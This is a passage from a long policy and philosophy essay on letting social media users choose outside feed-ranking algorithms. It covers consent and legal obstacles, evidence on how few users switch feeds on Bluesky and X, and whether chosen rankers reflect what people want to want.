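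A law that made platforms admit outside rankers would need a consent rule for friends' posts, and much would depend on how that rule treated friends who didn't answer. Suppose Dana has 200 friends, of whom 20 would agree if asked, 20 would object, and 160 would ignore the question. Her ranker could use posts from 20 friends if silence meant no and from 180 if it meant yes, even though the friends' opinions would be the same. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides for everyone, whichever ranker they choose, how to weigh a user's interest in a better feed against friends' interest in keeping their posts where they put them.

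Running the ranker on the platform's computers, as Wolfram suggested, or on Dana's phone would reduce the conflict, provided the program couldn't send her friends' posts out. Somebody would still have to check that it couldn't. An independent inspector would probably be better for this than the platform, which could use privacy as an excuse to reject a competitor.

### A duty that no legislature has imposed

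The EU considered requiring social networks to connect with each other when it wrote the Digital Markets Act of 2022, a competition law for the largest technology companies. According to the California committee's analysis, the final version limited the requirement to messaging services. But Article 6(9) of the act lets users of the largest services take their data elsewhere, continuously and in real time, so Europeans already have something like the main part of Utah's law.

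| Law | Offer a non-profiled feed | Set a default | Share data with other services | Admit third-party rankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for very large platforms | No | No | No |
| EU Digital Markets Act | No | No | The user's own data; messaging | No |
| China's 2022 regulations | Yes, or an off switch | No | No | No |
| California and New York laws on minors | For minors | For minors, unless a parent consents | No | No |
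| Utah Digital Choice Act | No | No | Yes | No |
| South Dakota SB 111 | No | No | From July 2027 | No |

Middleware for ranking needs the duty in the last column. In 2020, Fukuyama's group at Stanford thought regulation would have to open the platforms to outside providers, but six years later lawmakers have mostly worked on the other duties. A user in Amsterdam can now keep a chronological feed on Instagram, and a user in Salt Lake City can take a list of friends to another network, but neither has a legal right to use someone else's ranker inside the app. On the largest platforms, the second premise therefore still depends on the company's permission.

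### The First Amendment objection

An American law that required platforms to let users choose third-party ranking algorithms would face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a mix of speech it prefers.

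Business groups opposing California's bill rely on this passage to argue that letting users send their social graphs to any platform would force the receiving platform to display material it doesn't want. NetChoice made a similar argument when it asked South Dakota's governor to veto SB 111, and added that the law would take companies' property without payment and burden interstate commerce. The governor signed the bill four days later, on 10 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *SD SB111* (2026).

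The argument about unwanted display is weak against South Dakota's law and Utah's amended one, since neither requires a service to receive data. It would be much stronger against a duty to admit rankers, because Instagram would then have to show Dana posts in an order Meta had not chosen and might dislike. Keller argued that middleware is compatible with the First Amendment when users choose the filtering, but a law compelling platforms to host the filters is harder to defend.

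A state could reasonably reply that Dana would be choosing the mix of posts, not the state, and that Meta could still offer its own feed beside the others. It could also point out that the majority in *Moody* said it wasn't deciding about feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without applying any content standards of the platform's own. A formula that adds up predicted likes and replies looks much like such an algorithm. But platforms also remove posts that break their rules and demote others, and they would surely argue that the feed as a whole reflects their standards. No court has ruled on a duty to admit rankers, so the outcome is hard to predict.

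The most relevant court decisions concern minors, and they conflict. In *Zoulek v. Hass; NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024), a federal judge blocked Utah's restrictions on minors' accounts under the First Amendment, and Tech Policy Press' *NetChoice v. Reyes* tracker lists nothing after that order. EPIC argues that rules about autoplay and endless feeds are constitutional because they regulate design regardless of what the posts are about. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states declined to block the feed provision of California's SB 976. In June 2026, another appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories* criticises the Ohio decision as the product of a moral panic. Judges often accept such laws because children are involved, so these decisions may not help a state that wants to give adults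 a choice of ranking algorithm.

### Liability as a reason to offer choice

A European court ruling may have given platforms a reason to let users choose their ranking algorithms, which no statute had done. A service that merely stores what users post is normally not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about. On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union limited this protection in a case about pornographic websites and an app that warns drivers of police checks. Its press release, *Information society services* (2026), explains that a company loses the protection if its algorithm determines how, and in what order of priority, posts spread, because the company then controls them. The judges were interpreting an older directive, but the ruling also has important implications for the Digital Services Act, according to Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe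 harbour for online platforms*.

A court in Frankfurt applied the ruling to Meta on 16 September 2026 and held it liable for scam content that impersonated a financial education company. The judges added that social networks could keep their protection if they essentially left the selection of posts to users, and named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, points out that the judges wrongly believed Bluesky's feeds were purely chronological. Hof argues that the court's reasoning should still apply when users choose an algorithm, because they are still making the choice. The court didn't decide this, and Bluesky might find it hard to defend its own Discover feed with this argument.

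If the argument succeeds, a platform could lower its legal risk by admitting outside rankers, which might persuade some companies more than a fine of $2,500. But someone else would have to bear that risk. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Singular*, imagines a false post that calls someone a scammer and reaches a hundred thousand people because a feed promoted it. On Facebook, one company stores the post, ranks it and runs the app. On Bluesky, three parties may do these jobs, and the court's test doesn't make clear which of them is responsible. Bluesky could argue that it didn't choose the order, and the feed's operator could argue that it never stored the post. If judges held the operator responsible, the defendant might be an unpaid hobbyist.

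## How many people change their feed

The third premise is that people will pick outside rankers if a platform admits them. Unless they do, admitting the rankers changes little. The main reason to doubt this premise is default stickiness, the tendency of people to keep the option they get without choosing. Default stickiness has several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would make more people switch |
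|---|---|---|
| Inertia | A reader means to try another feed but never gets round to it | A prompt, or a different default |
| Ignorance | The reader doesn't know that other feeds exist | Publicity |
| Search costs | Finding a good feed among tens of thousands takes too long | Better search and recommendations |
| Obstructive design | The platform hides the option or keeps undoing the choice | A rule like the Dutch court's |
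| A worse alternative | The other feed lacks good posts or useful functions | Better rankers |
| Satisfaction | The reader likes the default | Nothing, and nothing needs to |

People who keep the default because they like it already have a ranker that suits them, so a low switching rate counts against the third premise only to the extent that the other five causes explain it.

### Likes for custom feeds on Bluesky

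Bluesky encourages people to change feeds, so obstructive design probably doesn't explain why they stay on the default there. Zhou and colleagues measured uptake using data they collected from the network in January 2026. Of the 88,302 feeds in their dataset, 49,069 had at least one subscriber and the other 44% had none. Among feeds with any subscribers, the median had three. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000, and the largest had 50,757.

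These "subscribers" are people who pressed the like button on a feed's page. Zhou and colleagues used likes because Bluesky doesn't publish who has pinned or viewed a feed. Their total of 1,319,921 likers almost exactly equals the number of feeds with a subscriber multiplied by the average of 26.9 each, so it seems to count likes rather than distinct people. Someone who liked five feeds would be counted five times. Even if nobody had liked more than one feed, only about 4% of the 33.2 million accounts they found would have liked any.

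The true share is probably about half that. In *Bluesky*, Quelle and Bovet (2025) counted distinct people in an earlier dataset that ended in May 2024. Of about five million users, 139,033 (2.8%) had liked a feed, giving 295,902 likes in total, or about two each. (Quelle and Bovet's text puts the average at more than fourteen feeds each, but the labels on two rows of their data seem to be swapped.) If people still liked about two feeds each in 2026, roughly 620,000 people gave the 1.3 million likes, which is just under 2% of accounts. The most-liked feed in 2024 was Bluesky's own, now called Discover, so some of those likes don't show that anyone had picked an outside ranker.

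Likes are a poor measure of use, though, because many people surely read a feed without liking its page. Most of the 33.2 million accounts also belong to people who rarely open the app, since only about a million people like anything on Bluesky on a given day. The share among regular users could be several times higher. Graze, the feed-building company, said in a newsletter that it had delivered feeds to five million readers on Bluesky. That number presumably includes everyone who ever opened one of its feeds, even by accident, but it is almost four times the number of likes for all feeds combined.

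Likes can also exaggerate use. The website *Bluesky For You feed playground* includes a request for people who enjoy the For You feed to like it so that others will discover it, so a like may be a recommendation as much as a subscription. Some people also like a feed and never return. Zhou and colleagues found that 78.8% of all feeds had no user who had both liked the feed and recently interacted with a post in it. Excluding feeds with no likes, which can't have such a user, the share is still about 62%.

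### How popular feeds found their readers

Operators can count their own readers more directly. According to Spacecowboy, about 72,000 people loaded the For You feed each day in April 2026, which is more than the number of likes any feed had in January. That 72,000 is equal to about 7% of the million or so people who like something on Bluesky each day. The share of all daily users is somewhat lower, because the million leaves out people who only read.

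MySky, the feed with adjustable sliders, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). It is unclear whether these are daily users or everyone who had ever tried the feed. One also can't simply add the two feeds' users together, because people who try one new feed are more likely than others to try a second.

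For You seems to have spread mainly through personal recommendations. The newsletter Connected Places reported that many users were recommending it, often over Discover. Greenwood and Garg describe the same pattern for Paper Skygest, their feed of posts about research. They announced it in a post on Bluesky and asked people they knew to spread the word. Almost all later growth came from users telling others about it, and as far as they know, Bluesky's own tools for finding feeds contributed little.

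Word of mouth can work well, but it doesn't reach everyone who would benefit. Paper Skygest averaged about 1,600 users a week between March and September 2025, while research cited by Greenwood and Garg had identified more than 300,000 academics on Bluesky. Some of them had probably stopped using Bluesky or preferred to read about something else. But it is hard to believe that only one in 200 would want a free feed of their colleagues' papers, so part of the gap must be due to academics not knowing about the feed or finding it too much effort to look for one. This fits the feed operators' complaints that Bluesky should do more to help people find feeds.

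People who do find a feed often leave it. About half of Paper Skygest's users, excluding those who left within their first five visits, hardly returned after the first week. The rest were using it almost as much sixteen weeks later as in their second week. The people who left aren't evidence against the third premise, since trying a feed and rejecting it is also a way of using the choice.

### A second tab on X, and a missing number in Europe

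People switch more often when the alternative is easy to see. In 2023, X's chronological "Following" feed was one tap away from the default algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that 76% of the active American users they surveyed said they were using the algorithmic feed, while 24% had switched to the chronological one.

This 24% is much higher than any single custom feed's share of Bluesky's users, which suggests that the effort of finding a feed matters a lot. X users had to consider only one alternative, with a name that explained it, while Bluesky users have tens of thousands made by strangers. But the survey covered only people who used X at least several times a month, and casual users probably switch less. The alternative was also X's own, so the survey shows that a substantial minority will change feeds, but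 not whether they would trust an outsider to rank posts.

There seems to be no equivalent figure for Europe, where very large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling. Two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission evidently didn't have this information. Fabbri's review of the Dutch case against Meta, which covers events into July 2026, gives no figure for the Netherlands either, and ends with the question of whether people will use the control the court gave them.

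Meta could probably find out why so few people change their feed by comparing the Netherlands, where the court's order applies, with Belgium, where it doesn't. If far more people now use the option in the Netherlands, obstructive design was a large part of the reason. If use is similar in both countries, inertia or satisfaction is a better explanation, and court orders about menus won't achieve much.

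TikTok reported that by March 2025, 2.6 million people in the EU had used a different kind of control, one that filters out particular words or hashtags. TikTok counts as a very large platform, which means it has at least 45 million monthly users there, so no more than about 6% of them have used the filter.

### Screen-time tools for teenagers

TikTok's number appears in *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report that compares what Meta and TikTok told European regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits. The lawsuits concern harm to minors, and many of the documents are about tools for limiting time in the app.

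In 2023 TikTok switched on a daily screen-time reminder for everyone, and between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had it. Users had to turn on break reminders themselves, and only about 1.5% did. Between 0.7% and 1.8% had sleep reminders on. Instagram offered teenagers a similar break reminder. Before the launch, Meta predicted that 99% of them wouldn't use it, and 0.4% turned it on.

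TikTok's documents also help separate the causes. Between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the survey, said they wanted more tools of this kind, so satisfaction isn't the whole explanation. Only 37% knew that the tools existed, so lack of awareness was part of the cause. But even if everyone who turned on break reminders was among that 37%, they made up only about 4% of the group. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings, which suggests obstructive design. TikTok's managers also had a motive to make the tools hard to use, since they approved them on the condition that they cut time in the app by no more than 5%.

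Demand for rankers could easily be higher than for these tools, because a new ranker offers people a better version of something they enjoy, while a break reminder prompts them to stop. The people in the documents are often teenagers, and much of the evidence comes from the plaintiffs' side. Meta and TikTok say they haven't yet had a full chance to present their own evidence.

A closer comparison is Instagram's "Not Interested" button, which changes what the ranker shows. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 0.029% of users pressed it, or about three in 10,000. Pressing the button takes effort each time and improves the feed only gradually, whereas users have to pick a new ranker only once. Still, the low figure is a reason to doubt that most people will adjust their feeds just because they can.

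### Moving people off the default

Experiments that assign people to a different feed can show whether those who stay on the default are missing much. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

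Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some had to switch and others kept the feed they already had, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in each direction.

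Among people who started on the default, moving to the chronological feed made little difference. In the group that moved, 78.9% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 80.5% of those who stayed. A broader measure of engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Well-being didn't change significantly either. If the chronological feed had been much worse for these people, their use would probably have dropped more clearly, although the payments may have kept some of them on X.

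An average effect near zero can hide large differences between people. If the chronological feed makes Ana much happier and Ben unhappier by the same amount, the average effect is zero, yet both would benefit from being able to choose. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test reliably for such differences. Their result does suggest that a typical reader on X gains little from switching to this particular alternative, in which case it is fairly sensible not to look for one.

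The effect also varies over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for everyone on a network. In the simulation, users each make 1.5 fewer reposts on average, but engagement rises in about a third of the months. Users also spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow.

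On Bluesky, readers seem to do well without an engagement-based ranker. Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one pushed down toxic posts and people who post constantly. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. People had a positive experience with both of the other feeds.

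Low uptake of custom feeds on Bluesky doesn't necessarily mean users are dissatisfied, because Quelle and Bovet describe the default there as a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, and someone who never picks a custom feed may be content with that. Satisfaction is a less complete explanation for keeping the default on X, because readers in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those chosen by X's ranking algorithm.

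### What a default leaves behind

Gauthier and colleagues found much larger effects among people who had been using the chronological feed and had to switch to the algorithmic one. These users became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime.

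The likely reason for this asymmetry is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. X's ranker showed users more posts by political activists, and people who moved to it began following conservative activists in particular. Posts from these accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that people assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. They can't rule out that people who pick different feeds also react differently to the same posts.

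A person who leaves the default after several years therefore doesn't start afresh, because the old ranker helped determine which accounts they followed and which posts they liked. Paper Skygest depends entirely on the list of followed accounts, and For You and MySky learn from past likes.

### Whether a few switchers can discipline a default

A defender of the third premise may reply that most people don't need to switch. In many markets, shoppers who compare prices keep them low for everyone, because a shop that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to please both. Likewise, if enough readers would leave a bad default feed, the company might have to keep it good even for those who never look at the alternatives.

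How many readers are enough depends on what the company loses when one of them leaves. Suppose it considers making the default worse for readers in order to earn more from it. Let *g* be the extra profit from each reader who stays, *L* the loss from each reader who leaves, and *s* the share who would leave because of the change. The change is profitable if

(1 − s) × g > s × L, or equivalently, s < g / (g + L)

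If the company gains 50 cents from each reader who stays and loses $10 for each one who leaves the app, the change stops being profitable once about 5% leave, so a small group of attentive readers can protect everyone else. But someone who switches to an outside ranker keeps using the app and may still see most of the company's advertisements. If the company loses only $1 for each reader who switches, the change remains profitable until a third of readers do so.

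Middleware has two opposite effects on readers' ability to discipline a company by leaving its default feed. It makes leaving easier, so more readers will do it, but the company also loses less money from each departure. The second effect would be smaller if outside rankers kept the advertising revenue from their own feeds, as some operators on Bluesky do.

The reply also assumes that the people who switch want roughly what the others want. On X the two groups differed only modestly. Of the people on the chronological feed, 63% had a college education and 73% used X for hard news, compared with 56% and 68% of those on the default. Keeping the default attractive to the first group would therefore probably also help the second. But if the company can predict who is likely to leave, a personalised ranker can give those readers a better feed and everyone else the more profitable one, which a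 shop with a single price can't do.

There is little direct evidence on whether users who switch feeds push a platform to improve its own. *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* (Perez, 2026) reports that Bluesky announced plans to improve its Discover feed in January 2026, while users were recommending For You over it. This is consistent with pressure from switchers, but Bluesky would have had reasons to improve Discover anyway, and nothing shows that For You prompted the plan.

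### Who decides for everyone else

The third premise is therefore true of a minority. Perhaps a quarter of active users will pick an alternative that is one tap away, and a much smaller share will look for a feed made by a stranger. For the rest, the company that sets the default still decides how their feed is ranked. Bluesky openly accepts this, and when it introduced Discover, it described its approach as giving people "sensible defaults" that they could replace (Tubefilter, 2023).

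Which default is sensible depends on whose interests the company considers. If 76 of every 100 readers keep the default, the company's choice of weights determines whether those 76 see the angry remark or the careful explanation at the top of their feeds. Any of them could switch to another ranker, so the choice is less binding than it would be if there were no others. But the company still has to weigh the interests of readers better served by one default against those of readers better served by another, and against its own.

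A platform could try to avoid this by setting no default and asking each new user to pick a ranker from a list. Users would then know they had a choice, and inertia would matter less. But many people in a hurry would probably pick one of the first few names, so whoever ordered the list would be making much the same decision as someone who sets a default.

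## Whether choosing a ranker shows what people want to want

The fourth premise is that the rankers people choose reflect what they would endorse after thinking it over. Much of its appeal is that people click on quarrels they wish they could ignore, but hardly anyone would deliberately choose a feed full of them. But a reader who switches feeds may still end up with one they don't approve of.

### Frankfurt on wanting to want

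The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this kind of inner conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read one more post. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that produces action the person's will. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug.

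An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes it anyway, he lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because his will isn't the one he wants to have. A "wanton" doesn't care which of their desires they act on. Wantons may reason well about how to get what they want, but they never ask whether their desires are worth having. Clicks can't misrepresent someone's view about whether quarrels should attract them if they have no such view.

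Suppose Ana reads political quarrels in bed most nights and wishes they didn't attract her. That wish is a second-order preference, and it is easy to confuse with three other things:

- Her long-term interest is what would actually be good for her, such as more sleep, whether or not she wants it.
- Her stated preference is what she tells a survey, which may simply be that she wants more quarrels.
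- Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, for instance that some of these accounts stage their fights to get attention.

Any of these can differ from the others. Learning that the fights are staged might put Ana off them without changing which desires she wants to have. She might also wish she enjoyed long essays on monetary policy, even though they wouldn't improve her sleep or happiness.

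The argument for the fourth premise is that clicks record first-order impulses, whereas people choose a ranker at some distance from those impulses, so their choice of ranker is a better guide to what they endorse.

### Two selves and one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only after a post that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The platform in this model wants to make users happy, but it can observe only how much they view.

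Let *v* be the average value of a post to the reflective self and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps going after each post with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". On average,

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

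reflective self's net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the posts the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones, which bring it nothing and cost *W* each. If the net gain would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Reflective self's net gain |
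|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that raised *p* from 0 to 0.8 would see viewing rise by 40% and might well conclude that people liked the change, although the reflective self had lost four fifths of its gain. If it then raised *p* slightly further, the user would suddenly quit.

Viewing would also rise to 14 posts if the platform kept *p* at zero and made its posts interesting for longer, with *q* at about 0.93. The reflective self's gain would then be 7 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length.

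An outside ranker that has only the platform's data on user activity can't identify what people want to want either. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reranked posts using only this activity would also have to favour engagement, however good its maker's intentions. Bluesky's For You feed, which learns from likes, has the same limitation. Someone who picks it avoids the company's commercial motives, but the feed still has to infer what they want from their behaviour. The problem is probably milder there than on a platform that ranks by viewing time, since liking a post is usually more deliberate than lingering on it.

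Tempting posts can benefit the reflective self. If the posts that raised *p* to 0.5 also raised the average value of a post to 1.7, the net gain would be 6, more than with no temptation.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supports the claim that clicks can mislead, but it doesn't quite describe second-order preferences. Its reflective self cares whether reading is worth the time, which is closer to long-term interest. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones.

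Clicks are a mixture of impulses, messages to other people and instructions to the ranker, and the ranker can't easily separate them. For *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Bluesky users before and after they tried a tool for building feeds. One had trained Twitter's ranker to provide a very good feed by using what they called "a lot of self-control" over clicks. Others followed people out of politeness, or used likes to tell a friend something and worried about how the ranker would interpret them.

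### Ranking by what people say

One alternative is to ask people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the Twitter audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues mentioned earlier, surveyed 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had picked for each person, while hiding the page so that they couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

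The political tweets that the ranker picked expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones and left readers 0.37 standard deviations angrier. Readers also liked them less.

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. Each tweet got 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political camps than Twitter's own ranking. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

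People who could consider each tweet calmly still favoured their own side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference and not just a reflex that engagement-based ranking exploits. If so, a ranker that perfectly served people's considered wishes could still be quite one-sided.

There are reasons for caution, though. The feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from the other side to include. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more from their own side. Many hostile tweets must therefore have had the same rating as gentler ones that could replace them, which suggests readers often weren't particularly attached to the hostility.

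The survey also measured stated preferences. Ana could truthfully say she wants more tweets mocking her opponents and still wish she didn't enjoy them. The audit is good evidence that Twitter's ranker showed people political tweets they said they didn't want, but it didn't measure what they wanted to want.

### Describing a whole feed

People who describe the feed they would like are less swayed by any single post than people who rate tweets one by one. Several recent systems let users write such a description, which a language model then turns into a ranker.

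In Bonsai, a user describes what the feed should include and leave out. A model suggests sources, scores each post from 0 to 10 against the description, and drops those that score 0. The user also sets how much relevance, recency and popularity count. The 15 participants, 14 of them academics, used their feeds for a median of 11 days. Of the 36 feeds they built, 15 included instructions to hide or reduce something, such as posts designed to provoke outrage. One person was pleased to get researchers' work without their politics. Another was relieved to like and repost things without worrying about the effect on future feeds.

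*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool mentioned earlier that reranks X by values. The values came from six published lists, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed them, from 0 to 2. Users gave each value a positive or negative weight. Among the 44 people who could use all 78 values, about 72% raised "knowledge, informativeness", 57% raised "usefulness" and 55% raised "wisdom". Like other browser extensions, the tool could only rerank posts that X had already picked, about 70 at a time.

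These choices look more like what people endorse than a record of their clicks would, but they depended on which values people were offered. People who could choose only from the shorter list that included "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those who had all 78 values gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the longer list let people be more precise, for instance by choosing tolerance or compassion instead. That is plausible, but it means that the weight people give equality doesn't reliably show how much they care about it.

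### Not knowing what to ask for

Many people find it hard to say what they want. One Bonsai user compared this to a judge's remark that he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Another couldn't describe their own sense of humour. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an "articulation gap" and test whether an interview could close it.

Researchers asked 400 people to describe a feed in their own words. About half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, and finally qualities such as tone. One person who had asked for news of "my community" explained in their answers that this meant northeast Ohio. The others wrote a second description using written advice on what to consider. Everyone then compared the two resulting feeds, seeing 20 Bluesky posts from each.

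Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred their original one and 23% had no preference. Written advice made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the original ones. Some thought the interview had made their feed too narrow. One Star Wars fan saw fewer Star Wars posts than before, probably because the added requirements ruled out too many of the available posts.

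The improvement is modest, and people judged the feeds immediately, on how much they liked the posts. A feed of low-quality but irresistible posts might do well on the same test. Popowski and colleagues worry that people with full control over their feeds will choose "candy" over posts that are better for them.

The interview may also have changed what people wanted. Interviewees rated even the posts from their original feed lower than did people who had received only written advice. Popowski and colleagues think the questions made interviewees more exacting, and observe that people often form preferences during such a conversation instead of reporting ones they already had. Participants often repeated the model's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Even if a person fully endorses a suggestion, the choice of what to suggest affects which preferences they end up with.

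### Choosing for show and giving up

People might choose a ranker because of what the choice suggests about them, even if nobody else sees it. One Bonsai user said that any feed creates an echo chamber, but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it would be wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out.

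It isn't obvious what that person endorsed. Their reluctance may have come from guilt they would reject on reflection, or from a sincere belief that one shouldn't look away. Clicks wouldn't have settled this either. But having to write the wish down raised a moral question that scrolling hadn't, which is some evidence that choosing a feed involves a different kind of thinking.

Six of the 15 Bonsai users gave up on their first feed and either built another or stopped using the tool. Their reasons were mostly not a lack of willpower, which is what one would expect if people chose worthy feeds for show. One had asked for posts by people living nearby, but the system had no location data, and the many strangers in the feed felt overwhelming. That person was happier with a feed about print media and zines. Another realised that their favourite posts came from accounts they already followed, and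 went back to the ordinary feed.

Someone who leaves a serious feed after a week may have given in to temptation, changed their mind or found that the feed was bad. An outsider who sees only that they left can't tell which, just as the platform in the two-selves model can't tell why a session got longer. So low use of a feed is poor evidence that people never really wanted it, and heavy use is poor evidence that they endorse it.

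Users' reports of feeling in control don't settle this either. Stray and colleagues note that placebo controls, which change nothing, can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice even large effects of controls that work.

### Whether the higher-order wish should win

Even if Ana's choice of ranker expressed her second-order preferences perfectly, it wouldn't follow that these preferences should prevail. If a desire counts as her own only when she has a higher desire to have it, that higher desire seems to require a third, and so on without end.

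Frankfurt first tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. He later appealed to being satisfied with one's motives, which means feeling no restlessness or resistance toward them. Other philosophers appeal to something other than a higher desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson appeals to a person's judgment that an action makes sense in terms of their values, and Michael Bratman to the policies by which they govern themselves. Whittingham, in a thesis on autonomy, objects more generally to accounts that give some privileged part of the self control over the rest.

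The objection has force in ordinary cases. Someone brought up to despise celebrity gossip may enjoy it but wish they didn't. This wish is of a higher order than the enjoyment, but it may be just inherited snobbery. If so, a ranker that removed all the gossip would enforce a prejudice the person was taught and leave them worse off.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of answering the regress. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, focus on how a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural accounts, such as Gerald Dworkin's, focus on how the person came to have them. On a procedural view, it would matter a great deal whether Ana's wish for less politics came from her own experience or from a list of suggestions in an interview.

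A considered wish can also be dangerous. Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and the user explicitly asks for dieting videos. The user may have thought about the request and may even want to want to eat less. That wish conflicts with their long-term interest, and a ranker they chose themselves would give them the videos.

A defender of user choice can reply that nobody has to settle which of her desires Ana endorses, because the decision is hers either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* explains that someone who claims authority over part of her own life denies that others may control it unless she authorises them. That is a good reason to let Ana decide instead of the company. But it would be just as good a reason if she always chose badly, so it doesn't support the premise that her choice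 reflects what she endorses.

### Binding oneself and changing one's mind

The argument for the fourth premise also assumes that people choose rankers deliberately rather than on impulse, but whether they do depends on how the choice is set up. On Bluesky, feeds are tabs next to each other. If Ana adds a calm feed on Sunday morning, she can leave it with one tap that night, and that tap may be as impulsive as any click.

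Ana could protect her earlier decision through precommitment, which means restricting her later options in advance. El Malki and colleagues describe earlier tools that do this for whole apps. MyTime let people schedule limits on apps they considered a poor use of their time. They used those apps 21% less, while their use of apps they valued didn't change. OneSec makes people wait before an app opens. A ranker could similarly show only the calm feed after ten at night and make Ana wait a day before she can change that rule.

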